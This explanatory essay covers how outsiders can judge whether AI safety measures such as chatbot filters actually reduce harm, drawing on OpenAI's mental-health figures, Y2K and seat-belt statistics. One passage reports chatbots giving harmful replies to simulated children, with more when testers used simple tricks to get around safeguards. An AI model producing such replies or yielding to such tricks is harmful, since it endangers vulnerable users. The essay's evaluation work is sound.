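# Designing AI Safety Measures Whose Success the Public Can Observe

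## What it takes for the public to see that a safety measure worked

Developers try to reduce the harm that AI systems do by training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what the models write and holding back releases. Legislatures try to reduce it by passing laws. When one of these measures succeeds, nobody can count the crashes or poisonings it prevented. People may even conclude that there was never any danger, a mistake called the preparedness paradox. Public observability is the extent to which people outside the developer can tell, from evidence available to them, whether a measure reduced harm.

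Suppose a company adds a filter to its chatbot, a second program that scans each reply and blocks those that encourage self-harm before the user sees them. A few months later, the company announces that harmful replies have fallen by 65%. What would someone outside the company need in order to believe that?

OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had retrained the model behind ChatGPT with help from more than 170 clinicians. It said that replies falling short of what it wanted had dropped by 65% to 80% in conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared ChatGPT's mental health problems mitigated. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, wanted to know the basis for that claim. In remarks that GMX reported,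 he asked what an ordinary person can do except take AI companies at their word.

### Terms

A safety measure is anything people do to reduce harm from an AI system, such as a training method, a filter, a release rule or a law. The outcome is the harm that the measure targets. For a filter that blocks chatbot replies encouraging self-harm, the outcome is users hurting themselves after a chatbot encouraged them. Running ten thousand tests of the filter is an activity, not an outcome. Companies often count harmful replies, which fall between the two, because they are far easier to count than injuries. That count is useful only to the extent that fewer harmful replies lead to fewer injuries.

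The counterfactual is what would have happened without the measure. For a filter, it is the harmful replies that the same users would have received in the same months without it. Nobody can observe this, so researchers estimate it from a comparison group of similar cases without the measure, such as conversations in countries where the company has not yet switched the filter on. They also need to know the exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could occur. Forty harmful replies in a thousand conversations about self-harm would be a disaster, but forty in ten million would be only one for every 250,000 conversations.

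An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, such as when a user follows a chatbot's advice and is injured. If the user ignores the same advice, the event is a near miss.

An evaluation is a structured test of a system. A tester might send a chatbot a thousand scripted messages from people in distress and grade the replies. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates evaluations of what a model writes from evaluations of what people then do with it, and warns that many of the measures in both are proxies for the real risk. Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes how it behaved in testing. OpenAI published further detail on its October 2025 update to GPT-5 in an addendum to that model's system card.

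How much a piece of evidence should change a stranger's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. An observation with a ratio near 1 provides almost no evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of two chatbots, one that produces a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000 and another that does so half as often. If each receives 520 test prompts, the worse chatbot has about a 59% chance of producing no harmful replies, and the better one has about a 77% chance. The ratio of those two probabilities is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds on which chatbot was under test should still put the chance of the worse one at 44% after seeing no harmful replies.

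### Five conditions

The same reasoning applies to an announcement. It is good evidence only if a useless filter would have been unlikely to lead to it. Five conditions make that so:

1. The developer named the outcome beforehand.
2. Outsiders know the exposure.
3. There is a comparison.
4. Someone other than the developer can check the data.
5. The results appear whichever way they come out.

If the company did not name its outcome in advance, it can search its results afterwards for one that looks like a success. Suppose the filter does nothing, and the company tracks ten kinds of harmful reply, each with a 5% chance of showing a convincing fall by luck. If the ten vary independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show such a fall. Even if a working filter were certain to produce a convincing fall, one would be only 2.5 times as likely with a working filter as with a useless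 one. If the company had committed to one kind of reply in advance, the ratio would be 20.

OpenAI measured its update in three ways and, to its credit, published all three results. They show how much choice a company has in how it measures such a change.

| Area | Fall in undesired replies in real use, against the August 2025 GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies as clinicians judged them, against the older GPT-4o | Replies that passed an automated test, August model and new model |
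|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm, suicide | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

On the automated test for psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. OpenAI could therefore truthfully have put 39%, 65% or 89% in its headline for that area, because the three measures used different material and the clinicians also used a different older model for comparison. But a reader who does not know which measure the company had chosen beforehand has no neutral way to pick one.

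Success on one outcome also doesn't show that a measure succeeded on others. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that chatbots' replies on suicide had improved significantly, but that the same chatbots kept missing signs of other common conditions in teenagers, including anxiety and eating disorders.

A percentage drop in harmful replies doesn't show how many were prevented unless the public also knows how many conversations were at risk and what share of replies were harmful to begin with. Among a million conversations about self-harm, a 65% drop could mean that harmful replies fell from 100,000 to 35,000, or from 1,000 to 350. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Media Diversity Institute's *Growing concerns of link between AI and mental health* converts to 560,000 people out of 800 million.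 But OpenAI reported only the relative drop in inadequate replies to those people, not the share that were inadequate before or after the update.

The public also needs a baseline to see that harmful replies have fallen, and a simple before-and-after count can easily mislead. If newspapers report a death linked to a chatbot in the month the filter goes live, people in distress may stay away, and harmful replies would then drop even if the filter did nothing. OpenAI did compare its new model with the August one in real use, which is more than many companies offer. But it had also added crisis hotlines, break reminders and a system that moves sensitive conversations to safer models. For self-harm at least, it said the fall came with these "additional safeguards" as well as the new model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall was due to retraining alone.

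In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, Adler complained that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved. The complaint is too harsh about the replies but fair about the users, because OpenAI estimated how many were in distress at one moment and gave no earlier figure.

It also matters who holds the data. If a company's filter blocks replies containing certain blunt phrases, and the company counts harmful replies by searching for the same phrases, the count will drop to almost nothing, while harmful replies in gentler words will get past the filter and go uncounted. An outsider with a random sample of the conversations would notice within a day. OpenAI defined a good reply, built the tools that find the relevant conversations, and held the conversations. Even the clinicians it brought in agreed with one another only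 71% to 77% of the time.

According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a lab at MIT found OpenAI's newer model significantly better in conversations that mimicked mental health crises. The lab had worked with OpenAI on an earlier study, and the conversations were simulated, but the finding still provides some outside support. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would begin evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This is a form of audit, in which the examiner has access the public lacks.

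When a company publishes only good results, readers have less reason to trust them. If it tries four filters and announces only the one whose numbers improved, readers cannot tell whether the filter works or the numbers improved by chance. Preregistration, in which a developer publicly records what it will measure and how it will judge the results before it has any, guards against both selective reporting and choosing what to measure after seeing the results. A fixed publication schedule is a weaker protection. OpenAI adopted one in October 2026, when it announced new limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the company also promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027, with further editions every six months. But the company listed no metrics, as Rijo (2026) observed in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals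 in Q3 2026*, so it can still decide later which findings are meaningful.

### Documents, procedures and test scores

Three other things are mistaken for public observability, and the most common is transparency, the publishing of documents. In the same October 2026 announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and said that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. It supported this claim with links to two news reports. Rijo noted that the company gave no earlier quarter for comparison and did not say how many users or conversations were behind the referrals, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The figure counts the company's own activity, so a rise in the next quarter could mean more violent users, more users overall, or reviewers who had become quicker to call the police.

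Showing that a company followed a safety procedure also doesn't show that the procedure worked. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a review by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a voluntary international scheme. Few of them systematically checked whether the controls they had documented matched what happened in the world. Some procedures also require very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that this is true of OpenAI's plan for handling severe risks. If it is right, an inspector could confirm that OpenAI had followed the plan exactly and still not know whether anyone was safer.

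A good test score is not enough to show that a safety measure worked in ordinary use, though it is the most tempting substitute for that evidence because it puts a number on the system's behaviour. OpenAI warned that its automated tests used deliberately difficult conversations and that the error rates on them did not represent ordinary use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. OpenAI's 14-point gain on its self-harm test is within that range. The gain may well be real if the company ran both models in the same format, but there is little reason to expect 14 points in another setting.

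Researchers have done little to fill the gap between tests and real-world use. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited one.

### A safe system and a measure that works

"This system is safe" and "this measure made it safer" are separate claims, and either can be true without the other. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of ChatGPT's replies were harmful in a test with simulated child users, which a campaigning nonprofit published in November 2026. The share rose to 82% when the testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. If the simulated children resemble real ones, the 41% is a grim result for the product, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the safeguards worked. If 80% of replies would have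 been harmful without them, the safeguards cut that share by about half; if 41% would have been, they had no effect. The 82% figure is the closest the test comes to a comparison, and it suggests that the safeguards were stopping some harmful replies. This evidence is weak because the tricks also change the messages, which may draw out worse replies for other reasons.

The opposite error is to credit a safeguard when a model is harmless for another reason. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, point out that a model may look safe only because it is not capable enough to be dangerous. They therefore want developers to report test results from before and after adding safeguards. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they asked four older models questions about hazardous chemistry, then reworded the questions as requests that someone building a weapon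 might make. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, but it had also answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly, so limited capability may explain part of its low compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75% on the chemistry questions, yet GPT-4o complied with half the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Because their chemistry scores were similar, the difference in compliance points to the safeguards. But the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing the same model with and without its safeguards would have been a much better test.

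Which of the two claims matters depends on who is asking. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child wants to know about the system as it is today, and can use a verdict such as Common Sense Media's, which Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Researchers want to know the effect of the measure, and need enough of the underlying data to try to prove the developer wrong. Legislators need to know the effect across many companies, since they must decide whether to require a measure of everyone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that policymakers have limited access to information about how well different measures work. An insurer can't set a price from a 65% fall without also knowing the rate it fell from, the number of conversations and the cost of each injury.

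## Why successful prevention can look like a false alarm

A town clears the dry brush around it, no wildfire reaches the houses that summer, and residents conclude that they were never in danger. If the clearing saved the houses, their mistake is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the threat seem never to have been serious.

People often confuse the preparedness paradox with the prevention paradox, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. Rose observed that most cases of a disease can come from people at low or moderate risk, because there are so many more of them. If 1,000 people each have a 10% risk and 100,000 people each have a 1% risk, the first group will produce about 100 cases and the second about 1,000. Rose's paradox doesn't concern what people believe after a year without a disaster, but many people used his term for the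 preparedness paradox during the covid pandemic.

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that stops itself from coming true. In the Bible, Jonah warns the people of Nineveh that God will destroy their city, so they mend their ways and God spares them. The preparedness paradox would arise if the people of Nineveh later decided that Jonah's warning had been baseless.

Their reasoning would go like this:

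1. Someone warned of a disaster.
2. People acted to prevent it.
3. The disaster did not happen.
4. If the warning had been right, the disaster would have happened.
5. Therefore the warning was wrong.

Step 4 is mistaken because most such warnings are that a disaster will happen unless people act. People did act, so the year could have been quiet even if the warning was correct. But it would be just as wrong to conclude from the quiet year that the warning was correct or that the action worked.

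Suppose a government requires AI companies to block requests for help with attacks on power grids, and a year passes without an attack. There are three possibilities. If the threat was real and the measure worked, the chance of a year without an attack might be 0.95. If AI posed no threat to the grid, the chance might be 0.99, since people can attack grids without AI. If the threat was real and the measure was useless, the chance might still be 0.90, because a real threat doesn't necessarily lead to an attack every year. The table treats the years as independent and shows how likely each possibility should later seem to someone who initially considered all three equally likely.

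| Hypothesis | Chance of a quiet year | Belief after one quiet year | Belief after ten quiet years | Belief after one year with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat, working measure | 0.95 | 33% | 32% | 31% |
| No threat | 0.99 | 35% | 49% | 6% |
| Real threat, useless measure | 0.90 | 32% | 19% | 63% |

One quiet year barely changes the probabilities, because the likelihood ratio between any two of the hypotheses is at most 1.1. Ten quiet years make it less likely that the measure is useless, but all of that lost probability shifts to "no threat". The government's case that its measure worked is therefore no stronger after a decade of success than at the start.

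### The year-2000 bug

The best-known dispute of this kind is about the year-2000 bug, or Y2K. Early programmers recorded years with two digits to save storage space, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900 and get ages and expiry dates wrong. Organisations around the world spent roughly $300–500 billion on the problem, and January 2000 passed without serious disruption.

Everyone knew when the Y2K bug was due to cause failures, so the quiet January of 2000 was more informative than a quiet year for the power grid. If the danger had been severe and the repairs useless, a January that calm might have had only a 5% chance of happening. Hardly anyone now believes that was the case. People disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was little to prevent, and a quiet January was about as likely either way.

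The best evidence that the Y2K repairs were needed comes from tests that moved computer clocks forward. Thomas (2017) collected many of them in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* He had led a large consultancy's international Y2K business, so he was hardly neutral, but he names the organisations and describes what broke. When Chrysler set the clocks at one assembly plant to 31 December 1999, the security system would not let anyone in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility did the same in 1998, the computers shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

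Some faults got through anyway. A laboratory system that nine British hospitals used began miscalculating women's ages in January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. According to Thomas, the error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition.

There were probably other failures that the public never heard about. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, says that 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had described incidents in many of them. *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, in the Deseret News, reports that the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

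The sceptics' best evidence comes from places that did much less to prepare. Quiggin (2005) argued in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted, and that outside a few critical systems, fixing faults as they appeared would have been enough. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the United States and Australia planned to evacuate most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Little went wrong in those places, or in the many small businesses and schools that had not prepared.

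Quiggin also thought the answer could have been known in advance. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero.

Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, supplied better data than either side usually had. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had feared the bug enough that it helped persuade him to buy a secluded house with a wood stove and a well. More than a hundred departments and colleges at his university checked their systems. They found real faults, and replaced several laboratory instruments and alarm systems. Anderson reviewed the results and concluded that none of the faults would have seriously harmed the university's operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000.

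Fears about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and factory machines, were especially exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, the Senate committee noted, testing had brought the forecast down to 0.001%. According to Thomas's lecture, the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and 4% of those had a fault. That is about three controllers, although Kraft said it would have had to stop a production line for any one of them.

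Defenders of the repairs can reasonably answer that Italy, like other late starters, benefited from other people's work. Suppliers had already corrected products that they sold worldwide, and Thomas reports that better tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies. The Senate committee added that some late starters had turned their clocks back, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby. Quiggin replied that borrowed tools could not have saved Italy if people really had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asked why Australia had not done what Italy did. But not every country could have waited, because someone had to pay to develop the tools.

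Italy had also done more than its critics supposed. In the blog post *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin (2005) rested his case on countries "where almost nothing was done". But Thomas quotes figures that put Italian spending in 1999 at $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. Measuring spending per line is a crude way of adjusting for how computerised a country was. If Italy is a fair comparison, it suggests that the second half of American spending achieved little, but it can't show what would have happened without the first half.

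Most plausibly, the repairs prevented serious trouble in large systems that depended on dates, and much of the checking elsewhere was unnecessary. Quiggin takes a similar view in *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years. He still calls the wider effort overkill but agrees with his readers that fixing critical systems was important. Nobody knows how much money went to necessary repairs and how much to unnecessary checking, because governments never seriously tried to find out. Australia's official account of the A$12 billion national effort ran to 17 pages and, Quiggin complained, did not attempt to weigh benefits against costs.

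### Do voters reward prevention?

Quiggin attributed the overspending to how blame was assigned. An official who recommended waiting for faults would have been blamed for any serious failure, while one who recommended checking everything could credit the checks if nothing happened. This is the opposite of the preparedness paradox, in which the cautious official gets no thanks.

The most cited evidence on whether voters reward disaster prevention or relief comes from American elections. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential votes in about 3,100 counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there in the three years before each election. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. Its model predicted the vote share of the president's party in a county from both kinds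 of spending, the damage from disasters and the party's previous share. The model also included a constant for each county and one for each election, which removed lasting differences between counties and nationwide swings, so it tested whether a county's vote moved when its own spending did.

Disaster relief won votes, and an increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and $15 in the long run. The standard error on the $7 estimate allows for anything from about $1.60 to $13. Over the two decades to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on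 preparedness.

Voters may fail to reward spending on disaster preparedness for reasons other than the preparedness paradox. Healy and Malhotra listed the unobservable counterfactual among their possible explanations, but they also found that relief won votes only when it was paid to individuals. Relief shared by a whole community, such as clearing debris, did not win votes, even though everyone can see debris being cleared after a hurricane. It is therefore hard to attribute the missing votes to an invisible benefit, and voters may simply reward politicians for money they receive themselves.

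Later researchers have challenged the idea that voters don't care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In that survey, 69% said the government should prioritise prevention and 20% said relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors, knowing that any extra spending had meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising it on relief. A second survey in 2023, when covid was less prominent, again found a strong preference for prevention.

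Survey answers have little consequence for the people who give them, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state referendums. Voters had approved nine of the eleven devoted to disaster preparedness, a slightly higher rate than for similar referendums on other subjects. Politicians may not realise how much support there is. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe that the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

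The election results and the surveys are compatible if voters want prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents exactly what each governor had done, and few real voters know that much about flood defences. But neither study tests the central claim of the preparedness paradox, that successful prevention leads people to believe the danger was never real. To test it, researchers would have to ask people about a danger before and after a successful effort to prevent it.

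### Hidden failure

Years without a disaster can also follow a useless measure. Some writers on AI safety use the term "hidden failure" for a project that attracts users, funding and citations without making anyone safer. The people running it may never find out. A safeguard could even raise the yearly chance of a disaster, say from 10% to 15%, perhaps because people rely on it and drop other precautions. There would still be a 44% chance of five years without a disaster, compared with 59% for a useless safeguard and 77% for one that halved the yearly risk.

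Precautions sometimes cause harm. Thomas lists a faulty Y2K fix that left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. That outage was obvious, but if the fix had only made some later failure more likely, it would have looked like a success.

AI safety writers have discussed how both preparation and inaction can be misjudged. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* presents the Y2K repairs as a model for preventing a catastrophe from AI that does not do what people intend, and complains that the public remembers a success as a false crisis. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) imagines one civilisation that tracks and deflects asteroids and another that ignores them. The second will judge its policy a success every year until an asteroid destroys it, leaving nobody to correct the judgement.

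That is a good reason to distrust a record of successful neglect, but it doesn't show that any particular precaution works. A developer whose safeguards do nothing can also point to years without a catastrophe and credit the safeguards. The first civilisation is in a stronger position because it can show a sceptic its records of each asteroid it deflected from a collision course. No such records exist for AI disasters that have never come close to happening.

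### What breaks the tie

Organisations that don't adopt a safety measure can quickly help distinguish a working measure from a false alarm. Suppose fifty organisations ignore a warning, and each has a 10% chance of harm that year if the danger is real and a 1% chance if it isn't. If the danger is real, about five of them should be harmed. If none are, that result is 117 times more probable if the danger isn't real than if it is. A year without harm among organisations that took precautions would provide almost no evidence either way.

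The calculation assumes that the fifty are as vulnerable as everyone else, that their outcomes are independent, and that other people's precautions did not protect them. The last assumption probably does not hold for Italy. Road safety researchers have methods for finding fairer comparisons.

A log of faults found before repair also helps if it records how many systems people checked and what each fault would have done. Quiggin was right that a list of alarming examples can't show how common such faults were, but he was too quick to dismiss the stories of failed Y2K tests as anecdotes, since several of them name the system and the fault. Such a list may not show how serious the faults were either. A reactor is supposed to shut down when something goes wrong, so the Swedish fault might have caused a loss of electricity rather than deaths. The Cambridge survey was more useful because it included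 harmless systems as well as faulty ones and examined what would happen if nobody fixed the faults.

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* and the discussion below it attribute some of the Y2K success to how easily people could test their systems by changing the date. A chatbot company can run a similar test by keeping the replies its filter blocks and letting outsiders grade a random sample. If only three in a thousand would have encouraged anyone to hurt themselves, the filter is mostly blocking harmless text, however many blocked replies the company announces.

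Predictions are useful when the two sides expect different things. By late 1999, almost everyone expected well-prepared banks in the United States to be fine, so the fact that they had few problems in January settled little. Italy was a better test because the travel warnings implied serious trouble there, while sceptics such as Quiggin expected none. Australia's Treasury had also leaned towards the sceptics' view. *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, in the Canberra Times, reports that the Treasury was puzzled that Germany and Japan were rated as high risk, and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers.

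Anderson's predictions are better evidence than most because he changed them before the outcome was known. In July 1998, he put the chance of disruption from business failures overseas at 60% and the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20%. After seeing the Cambridge data, he wrote on 11 December 1999 that the risks in Britain appeared to be minor. If British hospitals and power stations had failed three weeks later, everyone could have seen that he was wrong.

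An AI company could take the same risk. Before switching on a filter in one country, it could publish how many harmful replies per 10,000 conversations it expects there and in a similar country without the filter. If the filter is useless, the two rates should be about the same.

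## How road safety statistics isolate the effect of a measure

By official estimates, seat belts have saved hundreds of thousands of American lives. Nobody can identify which people they saved, because a belted driver who survives a crash might have survived without the belt. Researchers estimate the total by comparing large groups of people, which they can do only because the United States keeps an unusually good record of everyone who dies on its roads.

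### Counting every death

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has recorded every fatal crash since 1975 in the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS). According to NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System*, a crash counts if it involves a motor vehicle on a road open to the public and kills someone within 30 days. State employees code more than 170 details about each crash from police reports, death certificates, toxicology results and other documents. NHTSA rejects inconsistent entries, such as one that gives the time of a crash as 11 a.m. and the light as dusk.

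The definition excludes some deaths. The National Safety Council (NSC), a nonprofit, estimates that 800 to 1,000 people a year die more than 30 days after a crash, and another 900 to 1,900 die in places such as car parks and driveways. These omissions have little effect on comparisons between years, as long as the missing share stays about the same.

Death counts alone are a poor measure of danger, because Americans drive far more than they used to. The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 13,253 deaths in 1921 and 39,254 in 2024. Deaths tripled, but miles driven rose sixtyfold, so the rate fell from 24.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 1921 to 5.50 in 1966, when Congress first authorised federal safety standards for cars, and 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026)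 puts the 2025 rate at 1.10. The latest figure, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026. It should be compared with the 1.05 recorded for the first half of 2025, because rates usually run higher in the second half of the year.

A change in the death rate doesn't show what caused it. In 2020, Americans drove 11% fewer miles than the year before and 7% more of them died in crashes, although their cars had not become more dangerous. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, tried to separate the causes of the long decline in road deaths. He found that the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% from 1960 to 2012. He estimated that safer vehicles, including seat belt use, cut the risk by 56%, and that everything else cut the remaining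 risk by 57%, leaving 19% of the original risk (0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19). The other causes included better roads, trauma care and drink-driving laws, but also the baby boomers growing out of their most dangerous years at the wheel.

Kahane calculated the 56% from separate estimates for each technology, not from the overall trend. The seat belt estimate best shows how this works.

### Two people in the same car

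Comparing injury rates between belted and unbelted people in crashes overstates how well seat belts work. If 10% of the unbelted and 5% of the belted were injured, belts would seem to halve the risk. Early researchers used this method and estimated reductions of 35% to 78%, but soon recognised the bias. People who wear belts also tend to drive more carefully, so their crashes are milder. Some people who escape unhurt also claim to have worn a belt when they had not.

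Leonard Evans, a safety researcher, avoided the first problem with a method called double-pair comparison. It uses cars with two people in front, at least one of whom died. Both were in the same crash, so whether the passenger died is an indication of how severe it was. If belted drivers have milder crashes, fewer of their passengers die as well, so the milder crashes hardly change the ratio of driver deaths to passenger deaths.

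Kahane applies the method to lap belts, the older kind that cross only the hips, using records of 34,889 cars in FARS from 1975 to 1985.

| Driver | Front passenger | Drivers killed | Passengers killed | Driver deaths per passenger death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbelted | Unbelted | 18,990 | 20,707 | 0.917 |
| Belted | Unbelted | 177 | 274 | 0.646 |
| Unbelted | Belted | 143 | 125 | 1.144 |
| Belted | Belted | 243 | 326 | 0.745 |

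In the first two rows, the passenger is unbelted. For every 1,000 passengers who died, 917 drivers died when the driver was also unbelted, and 646 died when the driver wore a belt. The belt therefore cut the driver's risk of death by 1 − 0.646/0.917, or 30%. The other two rows make the same comparison with belted passengers and give 35%. Using driver deaths as the baseline instead gives reductions of 20% and 13% for passengers. NHTSA's weighted average of the four estimates was 27%.

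Some of these numbers are small. Only 177 belted drivers died beside an unbelted passenger, so the 30% figure could easily be off by several percentage points. The method also assumes that belted and unbelted drivers would be equally likely to survive the same impact. If belt wearers were younger and sturdier, the method would overstate the benefit of belts. Evans (1986), in *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities*, checked how much the result depended on the choice of companion by using companions of different ages, in different seats, with and without belts. This gave him 46 nearly independent estimates for cars from 1974 and later, which had modern lap-and-shoulder belts. According to Kahane, Evans's work confirmed that these belts cut deaths by between 40 and 50 per cent.

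Laws meant to increase seat belt use brought back the problem of false claims and damaged the data for measuring what belts do. Kahane considers the FARS records of belt use accurate, or at least unbiased, until 1985. Then states began making it an offence not to wear a belt, which gave unbelted survivors a reason to lie to the police. Those who died could not misreport their belt use, so the data would have made belts look more effective than they were.

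### From a percentage to a number of lives

NHTSA uses the percentage and the number of belted people who died to calculate how many others the belts saved. Lap-shoulder belts in cars reduce the risk of death by about 45%. If FARS lists 100 people who died wearing one, they are the 55% whom the belts did not save. There must therefore have been about 182 belted people (100/0.55) in crashes that would have killed them without a belt, and the other 82 survived. This calculation needs accurate belt records only for people who died, so it avoids the problem with survivors' records.

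Modern cars have many safety features, so Kahane's model removes them one at a time, starting with the newest. For 381 belted drivers who died in head-on crashes in cars with airbags, the model estimates that 510 would have died without the airbags, 879 without belts as well, and 1,000 without steering columns that collapse on impact. Repeating this for every fatal case gives a total of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012, including 329,715 by belts. NHTSA later estimated that belts saved 404,000 lives from 1975 to 2019.

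Kahane calls it "a leap of faith" to assume that these survivors exist, because nobody can identify them. The estimated total also depends heavily on how effective belts are assumed to be. For every 100 people who died wearing belts, the estimate would be 67 people saved if belts were 40% effective instead of 45%, and 100 if they were 50% effective.

The estimated effect of a measure also depends on how credit is divided among measures. NHTSA's official figure for lives saved by seat belts in 2012 was 12,174, while Kahane's was 15,485. The official figure is the number of extra deaths there would have been if everyone had stopped wearing belts in the cars of 2012. Kahane estimated the extra deaths if cars had no safety features at all, then divided them among the features. Both methods are reasonable, but a minister could choose Kahane's because it gives a larger number.

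NHTSA once overestimated the share of deaths that seat belts prevent. A study in the 1970s had suggested that belts might prevent nearly 60%, but when other countries made them compulsory, deaths fell by less than that figure implied. NHTSA reanalysed its crash data with better adjustments for severity and got 49%. It then compared the rise in belt use with the fall in deaths in 11 countries and Canadian provinces with belt laws, which suggested 47%. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either figure alone. In 1984 the agency lowered its estimate to between 40% and 50%.

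### Before and after

Double-pair comparison works because some people in a car wear seat belts and others don't. But a new speed limit or a rebuilt junction affects everyone who passes, so researchers compare crashes before the change with crashes after it.

Researchers need a comparison group to isolate the effect of a road safety measure. Suppose a town puts speed humps on some of its streets, and injuries there fall from 200 a year to 140, or 30%. On similar streets without humps, injuries fall from 500 to 450 over the same period, or 10%. If the treated streets would have followed the same trend without the humps, they would have had 180 injuries, so the humps prevented 40 injuries, a reduction of 22%.

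The weak point is the assumption that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the humps. Researchers can check whether the trends matched in earlier years, but that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to match. The humps may also affect the comparison streets. If drivers avoid the humps by using nearby comparison streets, crashes will move there too, and the humps will look more effective than they are.

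When a law covers a whole country at once, there may be no untreated streets to compare. Researchers can then use an interrupted time series. They take many measurements from before the law, estimate the trend and the seasonal pattern, project both forward, and see whether the numbers depart from the projection when the law takes effect. Britain required people in front seats to wear seat belts from 31 January 1983. In *The Effects of Seat Belt Legislation on British Road Casualties*, Harvey and Durbin (1986) used monthly figures going back to 1969 to estimate that the law cut the number of drivers killed or seriously injured by about 23%, and the number of front passengers by about 30%. Comparing a single year on either side would have been much less convincing, because road deaths vary with the weather and the price of petrol.

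An interrupted time series cannot separate the effects of two changes that happen at the same time. From 1969 to 1973, the American death rate in FHWA's table fell by about 5% a year. At that pace, it would have been about 3.99 in 1974, but it was 3.60, or 10% lower. The national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which took effect early that year, could explain the gap, but so could the oil crisis that prompted it. The rate already adjusts for the number of miles driven, but a fuel shortage also changes who drives, how fast and for what purpose. Roads that already had limits of 55 or below would make a useful comparison group, because their drivers faced the fuel shortage but no new limit.

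### Regression to the mean

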